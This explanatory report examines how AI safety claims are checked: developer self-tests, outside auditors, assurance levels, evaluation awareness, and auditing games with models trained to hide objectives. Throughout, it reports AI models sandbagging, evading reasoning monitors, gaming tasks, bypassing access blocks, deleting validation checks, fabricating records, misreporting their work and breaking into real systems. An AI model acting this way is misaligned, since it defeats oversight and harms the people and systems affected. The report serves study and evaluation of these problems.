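# Who can check an AI safety claim: developers, auditors, governments, crowds and prediction markets

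## What a safety claim is and how a check can be judged

An AI safety claim is a statement that an AI system, a safeguard or a developer's procedure meets a stated safety condition. Most come from developers, the few companies that build these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The claims appear in blog posts, policy documents and especially system cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Customers, insurers and governments act on these claims, but few can test them themselves.

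Developers have mostly decided whether anyone else can check their safety claims. In late September 2026, executives of six companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The pledge is voluntary, and it settles very little because an outside check can be good or worthless depending on what the checker looks at, who pays, how long it takes and what happens afterwards.

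### Four kinds of claim

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which came out with the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, contains a claim of each main kind.

One is about capability, meaning what the model can do. OpenAI states that Astra reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale of dangerous abilities, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. More often, a capability claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry's own association, gives the example that a model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". This kind of claim takes much more work to check, because one good demonstration is enough to show that a model has an ability, while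 a tester trying to rule one out has to keep looking for ways to bring it out and can never be sure of having tried them all.

A claim about behaviour concerns what the model tends to do. OpenAI ran Astra through more than 54,000 simulated tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding tool, and reported that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A safeguard claim concerns whether the protections hold when someone tries to get past them. OpenAI claims that Astra is significantly more robust than Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model drop its refusals. A procedural claim concerns what the company does. OpenAI says that Astra and similar models go through an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model acts as its developers intend), which can block internal use. It also says that it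 monitors everything these models do, including their written reasoning.

Some of these claims are weaker than they seem. "Half as many flags as Sol" is a comparison, and a model can do better than its predecessor without being safe. A check can reject a claim only if the claim contains a condition that might fail. Procedural claims can be true and still provide little assurance, since a developer can monitor everything and still miss some harmful actions. In the same overview, OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

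How much of this an outsider can test depends on access, meaning what they may see and use: the public product, the model's internals, training data, records and staff. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and read outputs. A tester with white-box access can also inspect the numbers inside the model. Gray-box access falls between the two.

Safeguards are the easiest for outsiders to test, because an outside attacker would use the same public product. Red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its faults, can start with an ordinary account. Outsiders can also partly test behaviour. The startup Gray Swan scores many developers' models on 17 indicators at its own expense. In one of its tests, the rate at which models gamed a task instead of doing it ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to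 UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, a second-hand account of a TechCrunch report. Such tests don't show how the models behave inside their developers' offices, with staff permissions.

Capability is harder to check because the public version of a model may refuse a dangerous request that it could carry out, so a test of that version gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding an upper bound requires a version without the guardrails, which for a closed model has to come from the developer. Even then, the score may fall short of the model's limit. OpenAI accepts in its guidance on third-party evaluations that if a score is still rising as the tester uses more computing power, it describes performance only at the amount used.

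An auditor can't tell from a product alone whether its developer followed a given procedure, just as a diner can't tell from the soup whether anyone washed the chopping board. To check, the auditor needs decision records, logs and conversations with staff. According to a survey by Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user as of December 2025.

### The checkers and the yardsticks

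The developer can check its own claims; it knows its system best and has the most to lose from a bad result. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test systems or investigate their behaviour from a separate organisation. Embedded evaluators do the same work inside the developer for weeks or months, with access similar to an employee's. Governments run their own testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. An auditor judges claims or practices against a standard and issues a finding, as accountants do with a company's financial statements. Crowds can also check systems, either by looking for faults under a bug bounty (an offer of payment for faults found and reported) or by rating a model's answers. A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the probability that a claim will hold up.

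The same four yardsticks fit all of them: accuracy, accountability, vulnerability to capture, and speed.

Accuracy is how often a checker rejects false claims and accepts true ones. In an invented example, developers make 100 safety claims, of which 20 are false. A checker catches 12 of the 20 and wrongly rejects 4 of the 80 true ones. Then 84 claims pass, 76 of them true and 8 false. Those 8 are false assurances, and they make up 9.5% of the approved claims. Without a check, 20% would be false, so the checker has roughly halved the share.

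Capture occurs when the party under examination, or whoever controls the checker, bends a check towards its own interests. Suppose capture cuts the number of false claims caught from 12 to 4 and changes nothing else. Now 92 claims pass and 16 of them are false, which is 17.4%, little better than the 20% with no check. The captured checker still rejects 8 claims, so it may look vigilant from outside, though half of those rejections are mistakes. The overall hit rate is of very little use for judging a check, because the captured checker gets 80 verdicts in 100 right, the same as one that approves everything.

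More generally, if a share $q$ of claims is false, and the checker catches a share $c$ of the false ones and wrongly rejects a share $r$ of the true ones, then the share of false claims among those that pass is

$$\frac{q(1-c)}{q(1-c)+(1-q)(1-r)}.$$

The share of passed claims that are false depends heavily on the starting share $q$. For the uncaptured checker above, with $c=0.6$ and $r=0.05$, about 2% of the claims it passes would be false if 5% were false to begin with, and about 30% if half were. Nobody knows $q$ for AI safety claims. Usually nobody knows $c$ either, because to measure it someone must already know which claims are false. Experiments in which researchers plant a fault in a model and then send in auditors are so valuable because the researchers already know about the fault.

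Evaluators can be captured without bribery or even bad faith. METR takes no payment from AI companies, NPR reports, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic chose for its embedded evaluations, also works with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in companies. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. None of this shows that any particular AI finding was distorted. The field consists of a few dozen organisations, so a rule against all ties might leave nobody competent to do the work. A government institute can avoid relying on developers' money, but it answers to a government that may prefer a particular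 result.

Accountability covers who must answer for a wrong finding and what happens to a developer whose claim fails. Both are weak at present. Evaluators typically work under one-off confidential contracts, so outsiders can rarely tell what an evaluator promised to examine, let alone whether it did. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, which would have the power to revoke an AI auditor's accreditation.

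The speed of a check includes both how soon a finding arrives and how soon it goes out of date. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with Astra before release but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. Haste of this kind presumably lowers $c$ in the formula. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model, the filters around it and the tools it can use.

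### The AI Assurance Levels

Checks differ so much in depth that "independently audited" means almost nothing on its own. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The level depends on the strength of the evidence, not on how well the company performs, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are seriously inadequate.

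| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What can still slip through | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, the model's reasoning text, a switch for some safety filters, some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
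| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
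| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Wholly new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

The big step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, where the auditor also starts looking for deception. At the two lower levels, the auditor looks mainly for error and negligence and assumes that the company is not actively lying. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most company statements without checking them. An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the developer's own tests and reads the release records to see whether staff followed the rules. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a well-resourced company that exploits every chance to cheat. Brundage and colleagues have arms-control treaties in mind for AAL-4, including a possible agreement between the United States and China.

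Depth also matters because of what they call abstraction error, where an audit is right about what it examined but wrong about the company. The auditor may test the flagship model but not a riskier internal one. The developer may loosen a filter the week after the audit. Or the public product may be well defended while the servers that hold the model are not, so a thief can run the model without the safeguards.

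Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "the peak of current practices", and count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach it. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI (roughly, general-purpose systems within a year of the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judge AAL-3 very difficult at the least and AAL-4 infeasible for now. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000–600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year at the top two levels.

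The scheme is a proposal, and some of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might well carry out such audits. It also includes no measured catch rates. An auditor with more access very plausibly catches more, but the table doesn't show how much more.

### Evaluation awareness

An audit at any of these levels relies partly on observing how a model behaves in tests, and models have become good at recognizing tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, define evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish an evaluation from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored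 from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest closed model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

A behavioural test shows how a model acts while being tested, and the tester infers how it will act elsewhere. If the model can tell the two situations apart, that inference also assumes that it acts the same way in both, which the test itself cannot establish. A model may seem safer than it is because it behaves well when observed, or because it deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities (sandbagging). It may also seem less safe than it is because it behaves badly in a simulation that it takes to have no consequences. Every checker who uses such tests faces this problem, so three evaluators who agree that a model is well behaved may all have been misled in the same way.

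It is less clear how often awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, saying so and acting on it, and a model may do the first without the others. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post its author calls very tentative, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a rigged task with a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement made hardly any difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was one task, and telling a model about a test is not the same as the model noticing one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a contrasting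 result, in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI found six of its models did worse in a safety test than in comparable real use.

So both the size and the direction of the distortion are uncertain, which is a problem for anyone who has to sign a finding. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

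One response is to make the test more like real use. OpenAI's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models suspect a test about as rarely in a simulated deployment as in real use. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models can still recognise a simulation built from real, anonymised conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. The method also favours the developer over other checkers, because the developer has the best supply of such conversations.

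## Developers checking themselves: what internal tests caught and missed in 2026

A developer has several advantages over anyone else who might check its claims. It has a good supply of real conversations, and its staff can test versions of a model that the public never gets, including versions without refusals. They can also watch a model while it is still in training, and they know where the previous model went wrong. By contrast, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with ten business days of access through an API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model, and based its capability testing on five tasks.

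A developer can also act on what it finds without asking anyone, while an outside evaluator can at most recommend action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a few staff a model trained for long-running tasks, saw failures that its pre-release tests had not captured, and paused access. OpenAI built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited use. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back a larger run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI within 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release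 over safety concerns*.

Self-checking is the fastest kind of check and could be the most accurate. But it is vulnerable to capture, because the company under examination pays the checkers, instructs them, can overrule them, and loses sales if they find something serious.

### Three ways to measure alignment

In December 2026 OpenAI described how it measures alignment. Nobody can test a model in every situation that might arise, so the company combines three partial methods.

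The oldest kind of internal test is a fixed set of tasks. When staff identify a failure, they often turn it into tasks with defined criteria and run them on each new model. The tests for GPT-6.2, the generation that OpenAI released in November, cover whether a model gets round an explicit denial, hides obstacles from the user, takes destructive actions, obeys unauthorised requests from other agents, or breaks OpenAI's written rules of behaviour. Because the tasks stay the same, the company can see whether a known problem has come back. Tests built from known failures won't reveal much about unknown ones, however, and OpenAI is still extending its tests to longer interactions and realistic research work. Fixed tests can also become less useful over time, because a test environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, which is better at spotting inconsistent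 data or obstacles that seem deliberately placed.

OpenAI also monitors its models during training and in real use. During reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, staff track flags for misbehaviour from step to step and use them to decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. They also monitor the company's own use of its models, which revealed a problem that a test written in advance would probably have missed. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them as well.

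OpenAI lists several gaps in observation, too. Monitors miss things, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. Users and tasks keep changing, which makes it hard to compare two models. OpenAI's researchers also work differently from its customers. When a safeguard blocks a harmful action, nobody learns what the model would have done next. The simulated deployments described above partly solve the comparison problem, because different models continue from the same stored conversation. For tasks that involve tools, a separate language model simulates the tools' replies, using a snapshot of the code and a record of the original session.

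The newest method uses AI agents as auditors. OpenAI gives them a lot of computing power to look for failures that are too rare to show up in ordinary use or too serious to wait for. An agent changes the task or its surroundings, watches how the model responds and adapts its next attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked them, trying to cross the boundary of a sealed environment to recover lost data, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. This kind of search shows that a failure can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often, because the auditor keeps changing the situation until the model fails. OpenAI therefore validates the findings and builds fixed tests from them. It says the effort is still maturing and plans to publish more results.

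OpenAI has also compared how models behave in tests and in real use. Models that often metagame (roughly, reason about the test and what it rewards) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. This somewhat surprised OpenAI, since one might expect a model to behave best when it suspects that someone is watching. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what the model thinks the test is for. For example, if it thinks a warning is a puzzle that a capable agent should get past, it might ignore the warning even though it would respect it in real work.

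Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use. That makes the test more useful for choosing between two versions of a model than for telling the public how often a model ignores warnings. In the study, one developer examined one kind of behaviour in its own models, which is too little evidence to conclude that tests generally overstate bad behaviour.

### GPT-6.1 Astra fails a test

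On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. It also sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work.

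Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that, despite the regression, the model was more capable at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. This persistence may be part of the problem, because a model that doesn't give up easily will look for a way around obstacles, and sometimes the obstacle is a limit the user wanted. Jain told the *Journal* that the balance is hard to find, and OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression.

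GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's own standard for alignment in a released model. That standard is separate from the company's scale of dangerous abilities, on which GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had still sold GPT-6 Astra, with added protections. Press accounts show which kinds of behaviour worried OpenAI in the alignment tests, but they give no score, number of runs or threshold for passing.

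Outsiders could verify little beyond the fact that GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out in October. Developers publish system cards when they release models, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one. The recent updates on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page include a card for GPT-6.1 Terra but none for GPT-6.1 Astra. Successful self-checks are therefore harder for outsiders to study than unsuccessful ones, because when a check stops a release, the evidence stays inside the company too.

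There are still good reasons to believe OpenAI. It was in a close race with Anthropic and had a lot to lose by giving up a flagship release just to look careful. But it had also just halted tool-using work with its most capable models after the chatbot incident, which involved a different model, and its chief executive had joined calls for slower development, so another risky release that week would have been embarrassing. The fault was probably real, but one rejection under those conditions doesn't show how firmly OpenAI would hold to its standard when releasing a model is the easier choice.

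OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting that the two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

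Failing to mention an obstacle is close to one of the faults that got GPT-6.1 Astra shelved. The new model may still be far better. It gamed the task very rarely in Gray Swan's outside test, which is encouraging, but gaming a task is a different fault from failing to mention an obstacle. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders can't tell whether its successor met the same standard or a lower one.

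### Three months of unread transcripts

Anthropic did much worse at checking its own work that summer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that three of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The models were taking part in exercises that test hacking ability by asking a model to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional network. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to an outside firm called Irregular, was connected to the internet. The models came across real systems and, at least at first, treated them as part of the exercise. The earliest incidents dated from April.

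OpenAI disclosed the accidental Hugging Face attack on 21 July. This prompted Anthropic to begin searching its old test records for similar incidents two days later, after roughly three months in which nobody had done so. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of the search and had identified all three incidents by the second. It told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July.

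Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the internet connection, and neither had checked every network path before the tests began. Nobody monitored the logs in real time. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public versions, because the tests were meant to measure raw ability. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either.

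Anthropic had the evidence all along. In all four runs in the most serious incident, which involved an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, the model's written reasoning eventually included an acknowledgment that the system was real. Anyone who read those transcripts to the end would have had reason to raise an alarm. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or the network logs more thoroughly.

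Reading a few more of them would probably not have been enough, though. The three incidents came from only six runs out of 141,006. A reviewer who picked 1,000 of those runs at random and read every word would have had about a 4% chance of finding even one of the six, and would have needed to read about 15,000 for an even chance. Outside auditors face the same problem, since the moderate level of assurance described above relies partly on samples of logs. An automated search can cover every run, but it works only if someone knows what to search for. Even then it may overlook cases, so there may have been more than the six runs that Anthropic's review caught.

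The models in these incidents mistook the real world for a test, which is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness. Opus 4.7 carried on even after it had recognised a real system. Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees a possible improvement across generations but warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. The confusion may also be hard to fix, because developers want realistic tests that models can't recognise, and a model that has met many of them has less reason to think that a realistic target is real.

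Anthropic judges the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. There are good grounds for this, since the models had false information about where they were. But it is also the more convenient conclusion for a company that sells the models, and it fits Opus 4.7 least well. Anthropic itself found that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed. When Anthropic published, it was discussing an independent review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts. It deserves credit for disclosing the incidents, since it could perhaps have kept them secret.

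### How a model gets a "low" risk rating

The incidents changed one of Anthropic's most important safety claims, its rating of the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, the day the company identified the three incidents. In it, Anthropic noted that it had rated the alignment risk of an earlier model, Fable 5, as very low, and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

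This doesn't prove that "very low" was false, since a catastrophe can be very unlikely even if models sometimes break into the wrong computer. But Anthropic had been more confident than its checking justified. Some of the evidence that later lowered its confidence had been in its files since April.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, keeps the rating at "low" and refers to the company's August *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasons. The report argues that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm unnoticed, and that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm. It considers severe unknown misalignment very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour across contexts, and rates the expected harm from the kind that appears only in particular contexts as low. If a model is misaligned, the report says safeguards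 will probably prevent a catastrophe, although for the unknown, general kind it says only "somewhat likely". It also claims that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

Much depends on the claim that severe, general and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four grounds for it: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Taken singly, each ground supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". It is legitimate to get a stronger conclusion from several weaker ones, but only so far as they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each piece of evidence is three times as likely to turn up if there is no hidden misalignment as if there is.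 Starting from even odds, $n$ independent pieces reduce the probability of hidden misalignment to

$$\frac{1}{1+3^n}.$$

One piece of evidence lowers the probability to 25%, and four lower it to about 1.2%. If all four have the same flaw, they may be worth little more than one. Evaluation awareness could be such a flaw, because both the record of earlier models and the tests of current ones depend on how models behave when examined. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes in the reasoning but isn't independent, because Claude is reviewing a claim about its own safety.

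The risk report came out before Opus 5.5, so its rating applies to the new model only if nothing about the model undermines the report's argument. The main new evidence is Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far and was much less likely than recent models to overstep its limits. The alignment tests now include scenarios modelled on real incidents, so the company has at least fed its failures back into its testing. Anthropic also reported that, in tests of the model as an agent without the extra production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models it compared.

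Outsiders confirmed a different part of the card. Anthropic names METR and a firm called Frontier Design as external testers, but in its summary of the risk ratings it claims outside support only for its finding that Opus 5.5 is far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers and has not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. METR looked at whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research, or would do so now. It states that its summary does not assess the model's alignment and that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR did not endorse the misalignment rating, though a reader who sees "METR" and "low risk" in the same card could easily think it did. METR did the work unpaid. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR signed off on the final text.

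Outsiders can examine an argument about misalignment. Anthropic (2025) asked METR and an internal team to review its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, and published both reviews. The process was slow by industry standards, with the final version dated 26 October 2025, more than nine weeks after the evidence cutoff of 20 August. In 2026, the Opus 5.5 card came out three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card.

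### What GPT-6.2's scores might be hiding

OpenAI's later card suggests that these ratings are getting harder to support with tests. thezvi quotes it as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read a model's reasoning. Both GPT-6.2 models had also become less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI adjusted their refusals in response. These admissions are useful, and an outsider with an ordinary account would have had trouble establishing the first two.

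The biology results are the most puzzling. In OpenAI's own tests, scores fell slightly on tasks for the High danger level and rose a little on those for Critical, the level above it. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Two experts judged the model weak overall at devising threats. thezvi suspects that Astra recognized the evaluations and underperformed, deliberately or not. That is a guess, and the testers may have measured different skills. But underperformance would be a more dangerous error than the one in OpenAI's study of warnings, where models looked worse in tests than they were. OpenAI rated both models High for biology and not Critical, and a Critical model that underperformed in the tests could have received the same rating.

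## A blind test of auditors on a model with a planted fault

The suspicion that GPT-6.2 Astra underperformed in its biology tests is hard to settle, because nobody knows how well it could have done. Any auditor's accuracy is hard to measure for the same reason. When an auditor reports no hidden fault, nobody can tell from the report whether there is none or the auditor missed it. The auditor may learn of a mistake only after an accident, if at all.

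Researchers can test auditors by training a model to misbehave in a particular way, keeping the fault secret, and asking the auditors to work out what is wrong. They call this an auditing game. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known example in March 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*.

### Four teams look for a hidden objective

The planted fault was an exaggerated version of a real problem. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers. The reward model has quirks, so the chatbot may learn to produce answers that score well instead of answers that people want.

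According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, which draws on interviews with two of the researchers, Anthropic taught a version of Claude about 52 invented quirks of reward models. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate, whether or not it belongs in the dish. The researchers trained the model to put high scores ahead of what people wanted, and then to conceal this objective when asked about it directly. The project took several months.

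Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them had its weights (the numbers inside the model) and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API and read its replies, and it failed despite a lot of effort. Marks has described audits of this kind as a few days' work for a human team.

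VentureBeat describes two kinds of evidence that exposed the model's hidden objective. The first came from having the model write the user's messages. A chatbot can write the user's next message as well as its own reply, and Anthropic had trained this one to conceal the objective only when it wrote as the assistant. When researchers had it write as the user, it sometimes revealed everything. The second came from sparse autoencoders, tools that break down the activity inside a model into features that people can try to interpret. Some of these features were active when the model was processing its hidden objective, even if the question was innocuous. An auditor could also search the training data for whatever the model had learned to pursue.

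The API team could neither inspect the model's features nor search its training data, so it had to rely on the replies of a model that Anthropic had trained specifically to conceal its fault. The team's failure probably wasn't just bad luck. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the faulty model from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and found that attempts to expose the fault through their version's outputs also failed.

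The experiment showed that capable auditors with enough access can find an objective that a model's makers have tried to hide. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would. If auditors with this access caught only 37% of such faults, all three teams would still succeed about 5% of the time. The evidence comparing levels of access is even weaker, because it depends on a single team. One of the four teams failed, and if access made no difference, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the API team. The three successful teams also had both weights and training data, so their success doesn't show which of the two they needed.

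Anthropic also planted the fault for the teams to find, so they were all looking for a hidden objective that was there. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to decide when to give up. A deliberately planted objective may also be easier to identify than a vague bad tendency that emerges by accident during a long training run. And since the game included no healthy models, it couldn't measure how often auditors wrongly accuse one. In the earlier formula, it provided some evidence about $c$, the share of false claims that a checker catches, but none about $r$, the share of true claims that it wrongly rejects.

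### Automated auditors

People can't play the same auditing game twice once they know the answer, and there are too few skilled auditors to produce reliable statistics. An AI agent can repeat the game as often as researchers like without remembering the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the same game to an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internals.

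The agent found the objective in only 13% of runs and tended to stick to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. This large gain may be less impressive than it looks, because if runs were independent, just four of them would include at least one right answer about 43% of the time. The agents may have shared the same wrong ideas, or the pooling step may have missed right answers that some agents found. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game it used for testing, so the results may overstate the agent's ability.

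Two other agents in the same project did better at easier jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had specified in advance, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other searched for anything worrying and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though it produced many transcripts that a person had to read.

One model with one fault is a narrow basis for judging any method. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger collection of 56 models, made by training each of 14 behaviours into four models by different methods. Some of the behaviours are fairly obvious, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The models rarely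 disclose these behaviours because the researchers also trained them not to.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run at the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

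Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the audited model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing it. On these models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The scoring was also generous. A regulator would have trouble using an audit in which nine of ten suspicions were wrong.

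Some of the failures came from the agent's mistakes. In two thirds of the runs where it had a simple tool for continuing plain text, it never used the tool. On a model that cheats at programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers, one tool pointed towards competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and didn't discover the cheating. Another tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, and success fell to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. A better investigator could probably have learned more from the same evidence, so these percentages aren't necessarily the limit of what auditors can do.

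They do help with a question that Marks raised when he spoke to VentureBeat. He imagined giving a new model to all the people who are best at finding hidden goals, and said that if they found nothing, "that will provide some assurance". The formula gives a rough idea of how much. If a model has a 10% chance of a hidden fault and the auditor never raises a false alarm, a clean report from an auditor who catches 58% of faults lowers that chance to about 4.5%. A clean report from one who catches 22% lowers it only to about 8%. More auditors would help, but only if they don't all miss the same faults.

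### False alarms

An auditor who calls every model faulty will catch every fault, so a game must also include models without faults to test whether auditors can tell the difference. Two later games did this, and their results were almost opposite.

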